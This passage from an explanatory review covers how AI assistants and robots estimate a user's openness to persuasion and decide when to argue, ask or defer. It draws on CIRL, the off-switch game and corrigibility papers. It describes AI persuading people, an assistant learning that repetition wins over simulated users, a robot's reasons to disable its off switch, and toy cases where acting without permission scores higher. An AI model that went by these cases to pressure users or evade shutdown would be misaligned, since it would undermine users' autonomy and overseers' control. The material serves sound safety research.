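Several of these observations depend on the assistant asking a question, which the language models of 2024 and early 2025 often failed to do. The relevant ability is *theory of mind*, the understanding of behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. In most tests of it, the model only observes. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that even tests set in persuasive dialogues, such as the benchmark PersuasiveToM (Yu and colleagues, 2025), mostly check whether a model can infer mental states from behaviour or predict behaviour from mental states. A model could do well on such tests and still not try to find out what a user wants.

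The MindGames test requires the model to act as a persuader, who tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The target lacks four facts about the proposals, and the persuader generally has to disclose exactly the right two, because a target that knows everything will choose its own favourite. The persuader can't lie. The target is a scripted program that believes whatever it hears, chooses rationally by its own values, and reveals what it knows and wants only if asked.

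The 124 human participants played about 400 games in total, and each model played about 200 games in each of two conditions. When the screen showed what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When the persuader had to find this out, people won 29%, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than a 10% benchmark for chance.

People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, while the models did so in at most 23%. In games where the target's views were hidden, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, so it often disclosed too much before it knew what the target cared about. But people asked nearly as often when the answers were already on the screen, so their questions may have come as much from habit as from planning.

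In a smaller test of 20 games, o1-preview had to choose explicitly at each turn between asking and disclosing. It won 80% of the games, so it could evidently use the answers once it had them. The same requirement led weaker models such as GPT-4o to ask more questions, but they didn't win more often, so asking too little was not their only difficulty.

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and they may not fail in the same way. MindGames also tests only part of what an assistant needs to infer. Its target has hidden knowledge and values, but its openness is never in doubt, because it always changes its choice when the facts favour another proposal.

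### How beliefs move during a conversation

A newer model, GPT-5, has changed real people's minds. It could have done so with little information about them, since a strong argument may work on many listeners. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this persuasion turn by turn in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They recruited Americans online and analysed 255 completed conversations, one per person. Each participant rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the opposite side, usually over four turns, and the participant rated the claim again after every message.

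Like weight of advice, these ratings capture partial movement. The researchers sorted 84 of the records into two groups by how the ratings changed over time. In 44 of them, the belief hardly moved, ending 0.04 closer to GPT-5's side on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other 40, it moved by 0.44 on average, shifting a lot early on and then partly returning. This split is weak evidence for two kinds of people, because the grouping method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall.

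The early shift and partial return matter more for an assistant. A constant α cannot represent the drift back, and an assistant that judged openness by a user's first reaction would overestimate how far some users will have moved by the end. It might also mistake an effect of its own wording for the user's openness or resistance. Messages that relied more on authority were correlated with less movement, both among 32 participants and in 750 earlier debates.

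Agreeing with a claim is different from being willing to change a plan. The study comes closest to measuring that willingness in a group of 106 people who discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 changed their ratings significantly more than those of a comparison group, who talked with the model about something unrelated to the claim they rated. Asking for a rating after every message may also affect the result, since people may try to keep their answers consistent.

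The same study gives a reason to distrust tests in which language models stand in for users. Moore and colleagues compared ordinary simulated users with one that updated an explicit set of linked beliefs, a *Bayesian network*, after each message. They had a program argue by repeating a single sentence, such as "This proposition is true", followed by the claim. Averaged over many conversations, the ordinary simulated users changed their beliefs more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, belief in a claim about internet censorship rose from 0.03 to 0.92 through repetition alone, whereas real arguments left it at 0.03.

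Compared with five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, repeating the same sentence ranked first or second at persuading the ordinary simulated users and last at persuading the Bayesian one. An assistant trained with the ordinary simulated users could learn that users give in if it keeps repeating itself.

The Bayesian version looks more realistic, though the evidence is limited. Its conversations scored 81 out of 100 when a language model rated how human they seemed, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for the ordinary simulations. But the simulations differed little in how well they reproduced particular people's belief changes, and the researchers treat that result as a pilot.

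### Tracking readiness in counselling

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the hidden-state approach to whole conversations. Its system, PUMA, uses motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps clients find their own reasons to change. PUMA keeps an estimate of whether the client is in precontemplation, contemplation or *preparation*, when a client begins to make concrete plans. The client's words alone may not reveal the stage. A client who says "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks" could be confidently tracking their progress, worrying about side effects or thinking of stopping.

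At each turn, PUMA updates its belief, predicts how the client would respond to different counselling moves, and chooses one, such as asking an open question or giving information. The rule is to choose the move *a* with the lowest *expected free energy*,

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{belief after the reply})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\text{pref}}(\text{reply})\big].$$

*H* is entropy, which measures how uncertain the belief is, and *p*<sub>pref</sub> is high for the replies the system is trying to elicit. The formula favours moves that are informative and moves that lead towards change. PUMA's rule rewards lower uncertainty for its own sake, so it could favour another question even when no answer would affect what the system did next. In a POMDP, information has value only if it improves later decisions. A language model carries out PUMA's steps in response to prompts, so the belief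 is the model's judgement, not an exact Bayesian calculation.

PUMA is slightly more accurate than simpler methods at assessing clients. On 427 turns from annotated counselling sessions, it identified the current stage 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a model given a long prompt, a difference of about nine turns. Luo and colleagues also tested it on 2,382 turns from 133 real counselling transcripts. It correctly labelled the client's words as favouring change, opposing it or neutral 63.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the best long-prompt model, and its lead was larger in predicting the client's next label (53.2% against 43.0%). On the annotated sessions, its accuracy in predicting the next stage rose from 61% in the first three turns to 76% after the tenth, so an assistant that has to decide early in a conversation will be relying on its least accurate estimates.

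The evidence that PUMA can also move clients comes entirely from simulated clients. With the small model Qwen3-8B, PUMA brought 75.9% of them to preparation, compared with 52% for the best competing system. Without the part that carries its belief from turn to turn, PUMA brought 62.1% to preparation. The percentages fit a set of 29 clients, in which case that part would account for a difference of four clients.

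Repetition would not work well on this simulated client, because its readiness rises less each time the counsellor returns to the same concern. But the client enters contemplation once the counsellor has touched on 30% of the concerns in its profile, so the design favours a system that explores widely. Luo and colleagues do not treat the results as direct evidence that PUMA would help real clients.

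In one simulated case, a client was hesitant about an inhaler for a child with asthma. Two competing systems kept asking how the client felt about the decision, without making progress. PUMA's early questions brought out a worry about side effects, so it explained how the inhaler worked. It then turned to reducing the child's exposure to cigarette smoke, and the client began to suggest practical steps. The client's apparent reluctance to change was partly a lack of information and partly doubt about one particular remedy.

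The instructions for estimating a client's stage make less allowance for a polite yes. They place a client who says something tentative, such as "I'll try", in the preparation stage, and they don't treat a brief "yeah" as a reason to move the client back to an earlier stage. But people also use these phrases to end a conversation. A client who did so would count as nearly ready to act, and the counsellor might not discover the mistake until asking at the next session whether the client had tried.

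## Deciding when to steer and when to stop

An assistant that has estimated a user's openness must still decide whether to press for its own plan, and for how long. Pressing may persuade the user, but it has drawbacks whether or not it succeeds. A short calculation shows when the possible gain outweighs them.

### When one more push is worthwhile

Let Δ (delta) be the amount by which the assistant's plan is better than the user's, and let *k* be the cost of one push, meaning one round of argument or opposition. The assistant doesn't know α, the probability that the user switches, but it has a mean estimate, ᾱ. Another push gains ᾱΔ on average and costs *k*, so it pays when

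$$\bar\alpha > \frac{k}{\Delta}.$$

In the program example, Δ is 1 and *k* is 0.32, so the threshold is 0.32. If the five values of α from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start, the mean is 0.5, and arguing for the repair gains 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18 on average. One refusal lowers the mean to 0.25, so a second argument would lose 0.07 on average. The assistant should therefore argue for the repair once and, if the user refuses, do the rewrite.

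Three rounds of argument would still leave a small profit if the third one succeeded, but that is a poor reason to plan on three. Users who are easy to persuade mostly agree early, so a user who has refused twice is probably hard to persuade. The gap between what could break even and what is sensible widens as the stakes rise:

| Gain from switching (Δ) | Threshold (0.32/Δ) | Most times the assistant should argue | Most rounds that would pay if the last one succeeded |
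|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 8 | 31 |

The starting belief matters as much as the stakes. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, that half of users never give up the rewrite and the other half agree with probability 0.5 each time. The mean probability of agreement is then 0.25 before any refusal, and with Δ at 1 the assistant shouldn't argue at all.

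### What the full model adds

This rule simplifies the problem by treating the choice as a single episode, leaving out time, and giving every push the same penalty and every switch the same value. The mixed-observability planner (MOMDP) that Nikolaidis and colleagues use drops several of these assumptions. A solver computes a policy for the whole task in advance. The robot then updates its belief after each human action and looks up its next action in that policy.

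The planner can *look ahead* to later decisions. Under the simple rule, this makes no difference for a single choice, because every refusal lowers the mean. If a push isn't worthwhile now, later ones would be even less so. Looking ahead matters when what the assistant learns from a push can inform a later decision.

*Discounting* can make an assistant defer even without a disagreement cost. Suppose each push delays the job by one round, as it does with the table, and the discount factor is 0.95. Going along with the user yields 10 immediately. Pushing once and then accepting the answer yields 11 or 10 a round later, for an expected value of 0.95 × 10.5 = 9.975, slightly less than going along. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same push is worth 10.395, so pushing is better. The discount applies to the value of the whole job, so a small improvement to a valuable job may not justify a long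 delay.

*Progress on the task* changes the calculation at each step. Suppose the robot arm is three moves from the better bottle and its user will certainly never switch. Ignoring the time needed to turn back, the arm should carry on, because three moves against the user's wishes carry a penalty of 0.96 and the better bottle is worth 1 more than the other. With four moves left, it should defer to the user. This is why some simulated users who never switched still ended up at the better bottle.

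For the coding assistant, progress usually has the opposite effect, because repairing the old program saves less once the user has half of a new one. If this lowered Δ from 1 to 0.6, the threshold would rise to 0.53, and the assistant would no longer have reason to argue even once with a user it knew nothing about.

### Pushing in order to find out

Suppose a user is fully open (α = 1) with probability 0.3 and fully closed (α = 0) otherwise. One push loses 0.02 on average, since 0.3 × 1 − 0.32 = −0.02. If the choice will never come up again, the assistant should go along with the user.

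Now suppose the same choice will come up twice, for two similar programs, and the user will ask for a rewrite each time. The assistant argues on the first occasion. If the user refuses, it knows that they are closed and doesn't argue on the second. If the user agrees, it argues again, certain of success, and gains 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The average total is

$$-0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.68 = 0.184.$$

Never arguing would gain nothing, and arguing both times regardless would lose 0.04. The first argument is worth making because its value of information is about 0.2 here, ten times its expected loss. With two such choices, the first argument is worth making if the probability that the user is open exceeds 0.19, and this threshold falls to about 0.045 with ten choices.

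These figures assume that a user's openness carries over from one occasion to the next. In the hallway experiment, only half of the people who had switched with the table did so again. If a user who agrees the first time has only a 50% chance of agreeing the second time, the gain from the second argument falls from 0.68 to 0.18, and the total falls from 0.184 to 0.034. Pushing to find out is then only barely worthwhile. The calculation also leaves out what the user learns from seeing the assistant give way.

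### Where the deference comes from

Unlike the table robot, the arm doesn't need its user's cooperation, so all of its deference comes from the disagreement cost. The designer therefore decides how deferential the assistant is by setting this cost, which Nikolaidis and colleagues set at 0.32. In the program example, the assistant would argue up to four times at a cost of 0.10 and not at all at 0.60. The user's behavior can't correct the cost, because the planner learns about the user's goal and adaptability but not about how much the user minds being opposed.

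The same planner can produce either of the fixed rules. To get a robot that always follows the user, Nikolaidis and colleagues set α to 0 and value both bottles equally. The model then gives the user no chance of switching and neither bottle is better, so opposing the user can only lower the robot's reward. The equal values are needed because, with only α set to 0, the arm would still finish at the better bottle whenever it was close enough.

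Setting α to 1 or removing the disagreement cost produces a robot that always insists. With α at 1, the robot expects the user to switch at the next step, so it expects to lose about 0.32 and gain 1. If the user keeps pushing the other way, the robot can't lower its estimate of α, because it has ruled out every other value. It can only explain the push as a slip of the joystick or as a sign that the user hasn't yet seen where the arm is going. A coding assistant that was certain any sensible user would eventually agree could make the same mistake and treat every refusal as a misunderstanding.

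The arm avoids some needless conflict by copying the user's joystick movements when it is confident that the user is aiming for the same bottle, even if it would have taken a different path. Similarly, once a user has agreed to a repair, a coding assistant can let them choose the order of the work.

But a large enough gain can outweigh the disagreement cost, even when the user has refused the repair. By contrast, *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act on their own initiative, argues that an action the user hasn't authorised should be unavailable, however valuable it seems, and that the assistant shouldn't infer permission from the user's behaviour. If the program followed this rule, the disagreement cost would determine how long the assistant argues, but not whether it may change the files.

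### The table experiment

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues tested the table robot with 69 people recruited online and paid $0.50 each. Participants chose a way of turning the table, clicked buttons to turn it, and watched a video of the result. To encourage participants to choose the worse way, the researchers told them the table already stood at a slight angle in that direction. They excluded anyone who initially preferred the robot's way.

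Each participant worked with one of three robots. The *fixed* robot always turned the table the better way. The *adaptive* robot used the planner. The *cross-training* robot began by turning the table the better way, then swapped roles with the participant, learned their preference from what they did, and followed it in a final round.

The main measure was whether people who had preferred the worse way finished the last round using the better way. With the adaptive robot 57% did, compared with 26% with the cross-training robot (*p* = 0.036). These percentages fit 13 and 6 people out of 23, a difference of seven people. The cross-training robot had shown everyone the better way in the first round, so the 26% doesn't measure what people do without any steering.

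Participants also rated statements such as "HERB is trustworthy" (HERB was the robot) on a five-point scale. They rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). Satisfaction didn't differ significantly. The researchers think this may be because participants used the robot only briefly and through a screen.

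The researchers tested whether the adaptive robot's ratings were at least half a point worse than the cross-training robot's. They could rule this out for trustworthiness, the quality of the robot's actions and the quality of the collaboration, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is better evidence than failing to find a difference, which often happens in small studies.

The comments suggest that the fixed robot bothered people because it didn't adapt to them. One participant who had wanted to keep their own plan called it "incapable of adapting to my efforts". People who had held out against the adaptive robot said that it "understood which way I wanted to go", although it had opposed them at first. Several of the more adaptable participants made excuses for the robot, for instance that there was probably no room to turn the table the other way.

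### The bottle experiment

The joystick experiment used a real robot arm and 51 people from the local community. Each person did the task three times with the arm programmed in one of three ways: to always insist on the better bottle, to always follow the user, or to adapt using the planner. Of the 16 people with the adaptive arm, nine (56%) guided it to the better bottle in the last trial. Three others switched in an earlier trial but then went back to their own choice.

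Performance was the average value of the bottles reached, with the better bottle worth 11 and the other worth 10. The adaptive arm did significantly better than the following arm and significantly worse than the insisting arm, which scored 11 every time by design. The score excludes the penalty for disagreement, so it doesn't show whether the adaptive arm did best on the combined measure used in its planning.

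Trust in the adaptive arm averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than in the insisting arm (*p* = 0.010). Trust was highest in the following arm, but not significantly higher than in the adaptive arm. With 16 people in one group and 17 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

The instructions may partly explain the insisting arm's low ratings. Nikolaidis and colleagues told people in the adaptive and following groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't mention giving this warning to the group with the insisting arm. If they didn't warn that group, some of its distrust may have come from surprise or from thinking the joystick was broken.

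### How far the experiments go

Both experiments support the claim that a robot can get many people to switch plans while losing less trust than one that never gives way. But the tasks were short, and the experimenters decided which goal was better. Participants also had almost nothing at stake when they gave up a preferred bottle, whereas a user who gives up a rewrite may have to live with the old code for years. The switching rates of 57% and 56% are therefore no guide to how many users would accept a repair.

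The experiments also don't show that estimating adaptability was necessary. They compare the planner with robots that always insist, always follow or learn the person's preference, but not with a robot that pushes twice and then gives way. Nikolaidis and colleagues observe that their table robot always began by steering towards the better goal and stopped once it was confident that the person wouldn't adapt. A robot that simply gave way after a fixed number of pushes would often behave the same way. The planner should have a clearer advantage in tasks with several stages, where it can choose when to test the person, but neither experiment included such a task.

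Other researchers have built planners around simpler thresholds. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, the robot leads until its path conflicts with the person's and their stubbornness passes a set level, and then it follows. The robot in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) instead adapts to the person by default, keeping a range of acceptable actions open. It asks for a particular action only when the person has too often failed to take the steps that its own task depends on.

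Following first makes sense when many plans would succeed, because the robot gives up little by waiting. It works less well for moving the table, because the table may already be in the doorway by the time the person's choice causes a problem. Following first does at least show the robot whether the person's plan interferes with its task.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives a similar threshold for software that offers help. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

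Acting is a mistake if the user doesn't want the appointment, and doing nothing is a mistake if they do. Let *h* be the amount by which acting is worse than doing nothing for a user who doesn't want the service, and *b* the amount by which it is better for a user who does. Acting then has the higher expected value when the probability that the user wants it exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{h}{h+b}.$$

If users are either fully open or fully closed, the steering rule has the same form. Arguing with a closed user loses 0.32 and arguing with an open one gains 0.68, so arguing has a positive expected gain when the probability that the user is open exceeds 0.32/(0.32 + 0.68) = 0.32.

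Horvitz also describes how the threshold should change with circumstances. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should need more confidence before it acts. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is doing, which lowers the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which also lowers it. A single disagreement cost of 0.32 can't reflect these differences.

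Good timing can also make a push less disruptive. LookOut's users wanted more time with long messages than with short ones before it offered to schedule anything, so it waited longer when the message was longer. A coding assistant could likewise hold its objection until the user finished typing a paragraph, as long as it objected before the rewrite began.

Adding the option of asking produces two thresholds. Suppose the coding assistant can ask "How settled are you on a rewrite?", that asking lowers the payoff by 0.05, and that the answer always reveals whether the user is open. The assistant then argues only with open users. On these figures, it should go along silently if the probability that the user is open is below about 0.07, argue straight away if it is above about 0.84, and ask in between. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, asking is best only when that probability is between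 0.19 and 0.53.

Tang and colleagues generalise this to any number of options and show that some may never be the best choice. In the program example, asking a question would never be best if its penalty exceeded about 0.22, even if the answer were perfectly reliable. The assistant would then have only the threshold of 0.32. Tang and colleagues also warn against a fixed threshold that depends only on how likely the user is to need help, because a poor suggestion can do harm even when the need is real. The assistant can stay silent without giving up, since it can still speak later.

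LookOut, however, uses the probability that the user already wants the service, whereas openness, α, is the probability that the user will change what they want. If a user replied "no" or "go away", LookOut's animated character nodded and disappeared, but the adaptive robots carry on after a first refusal if the expected gain is large enough.

### When acting is as good as asking

An assistant can sometimes learn what the user wants by starting work and letting them correct it. Suppose a user asks for a rewrite, and there is a 60% chance that they want a new program and a 40% chance that they just want tidier code. The right result is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question loses 1 point. If the assistant gets only one attempt, acting on its best guess is worth 6 points on average and asking first is worth 9. But if the user can correct a wrong guess with a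 loss of 2 points, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly better than asking.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe REVOIR, a language-model assistant they built to make this comparison. They credit the concept of value of information to 1960s work on decision-making by Howard and by Raiffa and Schlaifer. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean, gives each a weight, and simulates how the user would answer a question in each case. It asks the question only if the expected improvement over acting now outweighs the burden on the user.

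On ADAPT, a test in which an assistant plans household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, when users could make corrections afterwards, REVOIR often identified that asking first had no advantage. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased.

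These results call for some caution because language models played the users, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a different user model from the one that tested it. REVOIR also defines success as meeting the user's intent. It could find out what a user means by "rewrite", but this definition gives it no reason to argue with a user who has made that clear.

### Why the assistant is unsure

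Each of these thresholds applies to a single probability. *Vision*, the 2026 proposal for assistants that act on their own initiative, argues that the source of the uncertainty should also matter. An assistant might be unsure because it has little information about this user and is relying on what other people prefer. Or it might have plenty of information about a user who chooses differently on different days. The predicted probability could be the same in both cases.

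Suppose an assistant using the adaptability model has two users. It knows nothing about the first, so its mean estimate of α is 0.5. It knows from long experience that the second user's α is exactly 0.5. The first argument is worth 0.18 with either user. After a refusal, the estimate for the new user falls to 0.25, and the assistant should stop. The estimate for the familiar user stays at 0.5, so under the model the assistant should keep arguing for as long as they refuse. A real user would probably find this intolerable, but the model subtracts the same 0.32 for every round.

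In *Vision*, the kind of uncertainty affects both whether the assistant asks and what it asks. A home assistant that relies on other people's habits might ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If that preference is already clear but today may be an exception, it might ask whether the user is working at the screen. If the problem is an unreliable sensor, the assistant can wait for another reading instead of asking. The user could set a limit on how many questions the assistant may ask.

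*Vision* recommends that the assistant stop asking questions when more of them won't help. The user may have no stable preference, or may decide on grounds that the assistant can't observe. The assistant could then choose the option that is easiest to reverse, alternate between acceptable options, or ask only when the consequences are serious. *Vision* supports these suggestions by analogy with related problems, such as predicting where pedestrians will walk, but offers no experiments. An assistant would also need a way to distinguish a user who has no stable preference from one it has misunderstood, because inconsistent choices could come from either.

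## When the user may be right

The calculations so far take the assistant's ranking of the plans for granted. Suppose now that the repair is better than the rewrite by 1 with probability *q*, and worse by 1 otherwise. Moving the user to the repair is then worth *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, on average. If the user's mean openness is 0.5 and a round of argument costs 0.32, arguing pays only if

$$0.5\,(2q-1) > 0.32, \quad \text{which requires } q > 0.82.$$

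An assistant that is 80% sure expects to lose 0.02 from the first argument, instead of gaining the 0.18 calculated earlier, so a one-in-five chance of being wrong is enough to stop it from arguing at all. How sure it needs to be depends on the stakes. If a mistaken repair would be worse by 3, perhaps because it would break the program for its users, the assistant needs to be 91% sure. If the better plan, whichever it is, is better by 5, 56% is enough, because the 0.32 is small compared with 5.

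### A refusal as evidence about the plan

This calculation treats the user's answer as unrelated to which plan is better, but users often know something about that. Suppose that users refuse half the time when the assistant is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If the assistant starts at *q* = 0.80 and the user refuses, Bayes' rule gives

$$q' = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.71.$$

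A second refusal lowers it to 0.61.

A user who can recognise bad advice also makes the first argument safer. When the assistant is wrong, this user accepts only 20% of the time, so arguing gains 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36 on average, slightly more than the 0.32 penalty for arguing. The threshold for *q* falls from 0.82 to 0.74. One refusal then lowers *q* below the threshold, so the assistant should stop even if the refusal revealed nothing about the user's openness. If a beginner refuses equally often whether the assistant is right or wrong, *q* stays at 0.80, below the 0.82 threshold, and the assistant shouldn't argue in the first place.

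### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human and a robot that receive the same reward, so the robot has no goals apart from the human's. The reward depends on a set of values, θ (theta), which the human knows. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ. Both see the situation and each other's actions. Researchers now usually call this model an *assistance game*.

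The main result is that finding the best pair of policies for the human and the robot reduces to solving a POMDP. The robot needs to track only the current situation and its belief about θ. The robot has a reason to learn what the human values, and the human has a reason to teach it, without the designer separately rewarding learning or teaching.

A robot should interpret a human's actions differently when she is teaching it. In one example, the human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if she did that here and the robot assumed she was choosing as she would alone, it would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses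 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A user's request can also be partly meant to inform the assistant, and an assistant that treats it as simply the choice the user likes best may misjudge what they want.

The inference therefore depends on how rational the robot thinks the human is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption in a simulated navigation task. The robot learned nothing from watching if it expected random behaviour, and it couldn't distinguish values that led to the same best path if it expected perfect behaviour. It did best when it expected some mistakes. The theory also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their policies in advance, which the researchers call infeasible in reality.

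In an assistance game, the user has authority over what counts as a good result but may not know how to achieve it. For example, a user may know exactly how much they value speed and reliability and still be wrong about whether a rewrite would provide them.

### The off-switch game

Another model, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), addresses when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative. The human knows *U*, while the robot is unsure of it but wants whatever is best for the human. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

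If the human is rational, she blocks the action exactly when *U* is negative. Waiting is then never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could have either sign. In the program example, suppose the rewrite is worth 0, and the repair is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise. Repairing without permission is worth 0.6 on average. Proposing the repair to a rational user is worth 0.8 on average, because the user rejects the repair whenever it would be worth −1.

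Now suppose the user misjudges which plan is better with probability *e*, regardless of which one it is. Proposing is worth 0.8 − *e*, so it beats acting without permission only if *e* is below 0.2. In this simplified version, the assistant should leave the decision to the user as long as the user is wrong less often than the assistant. If the assistant were certain of its ranking, it would leave the decision only to a user who never made mistakes.

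Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\text{incentive to wait} = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's choices track the value of the action. The term after the minus sign is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The paper gives the example of a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch because a toddler's choices don't track that value.

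A designer might make a robot more deferential by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but this also makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. In the game, the human is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about *U* elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. A coding assistant can read the files and run the tests, so if it deferred only because it was uncertain, it would have less reason to defer as it learned more.

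What the game supports is proposing the repair and accepting the answer, rather than silently doing as the user asked.

### Whether to follow orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a human who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot chooses whether to carry out each one. The human knows her own values but sometimes gives a bad order, especially when little is at stake. The robot infers her values from all her orders so far.

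A robot that always obeys repeats every mistake in its orders, but one that combines many orders can average the mistakes out. The second robot picks the action with the highest expected reward given everything it has seen. Since obeying is always one of its options, it can't do worse on average than the obedient robot, and the two do equally well only if the human never errs. Eventually it follows an order only when that order is the best available action. It has more to gain from disobeying an error-prone human, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants, because her orders are less informative.

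All of this requires a correct model of the human. Milli and colleagues show that a wrong assumption about how often she errs can change the optimal robot's actions by changing how much weight it gives her orders relative to its prior beliefs. A simpler robot that uses no prior and adopts whatever values best explain her orders acts the same whether or not that assumption is right. It is also at least as likely to obey her first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her values.

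Leaving out something the user cares about does more damage than including something irrelevant. Carla, for example, hates the old code and will have to maintain it for years. If the assistant's model covers only cost and reliability, and a repair is better on both, her request for a rewrite will look like a mistake however the model weights the two. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but eventually reached the best possible performance.

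The researchers also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many its model could have explained individually. If too many make no sense, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models lacked features and did no harm to the others. A coding assistant could use the same idea. If a competent user keeps asking for things that seem pointless, the assistant is probably missing something.

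Disobedience in this model means doing something other than what the human ordered, since the robot can't speak. An assistant that can explain its objection has less need to disobey.

### When each side knows something

The user may know about upcoming changes to the business while the assistant knows what is in the code. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer has the old or new operating system. The assistant doesn't know this, but it can tell which of the two systems the deletion code suits. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

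| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user does best by approving only on the new system, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-system code immediately and asks only about new-system code, which averages 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user, the assistant sometimes does best by not asking. But if the assistant can tell the user which code it has, the user can approve only the two combinations that work, and the average rises to 2.

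That fits a general result in the same work. If one side knows everything the other knows, or can learn it from them, that side can make the decision alone without any loss. For an assistant that can talk, this favours explaining what it has found and leaving the choice to the user. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the human only somewhat more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the best policy less deferential. They assume throughout that getting the human's answer doesn't reduce the payoff. In the program example, if proposing the repair reduced the payoff by more than 0.2, repairing without permission would again be the better choice.

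These arguments also fail if the assistant has the wrong idea of what the user could want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the robot's model of the reward can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. A robot that has wrongly ruled out the user's actual values can't learn about them from the command. Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly gives the agent separate objectives in a fixed order of priority, with those that protect human control ranked above the reward for its task. A coding assistant built this way wouldn't start a repair without permission, however high *q* was. It would sometimes miss a helpful repair, but its restraint wouldn't depend on estimating *q* correctly.

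### Four reasons to defer

In the formal models, an assistant has reason to defer because the user may know more than it does and because it may be wrong without realising it. Two other reasons are that the user may have the right to decide and that deferring may preserve the user's trust. In ordinary cases all four reasons favour deferring, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a retired programmer wants to rewrite her own recipe program in another language because she expects it to run faster. The assistant has tested this and found that the new version will run slower. She doesn't know more about this than the assistant does, and the assistant is unlikely to be wrong. But it is her program and her time, so once she has heard the test result, the assistant should help with the rewrite.

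An engineer who has worked on an insulin pump's software for ten years asks the assistant to remove a dose check in order to meet a deadline. He knows the pump far better than the assistant does, and he will be annoyed if it refuses. However, the danger falls on patients who have not agreed to it, and he can't accept it for them. He may still know that another part of the system already does the same check, so the assistant should ask. If nothing else does, the assistant should decline openly rather than pretend to have removed the check.

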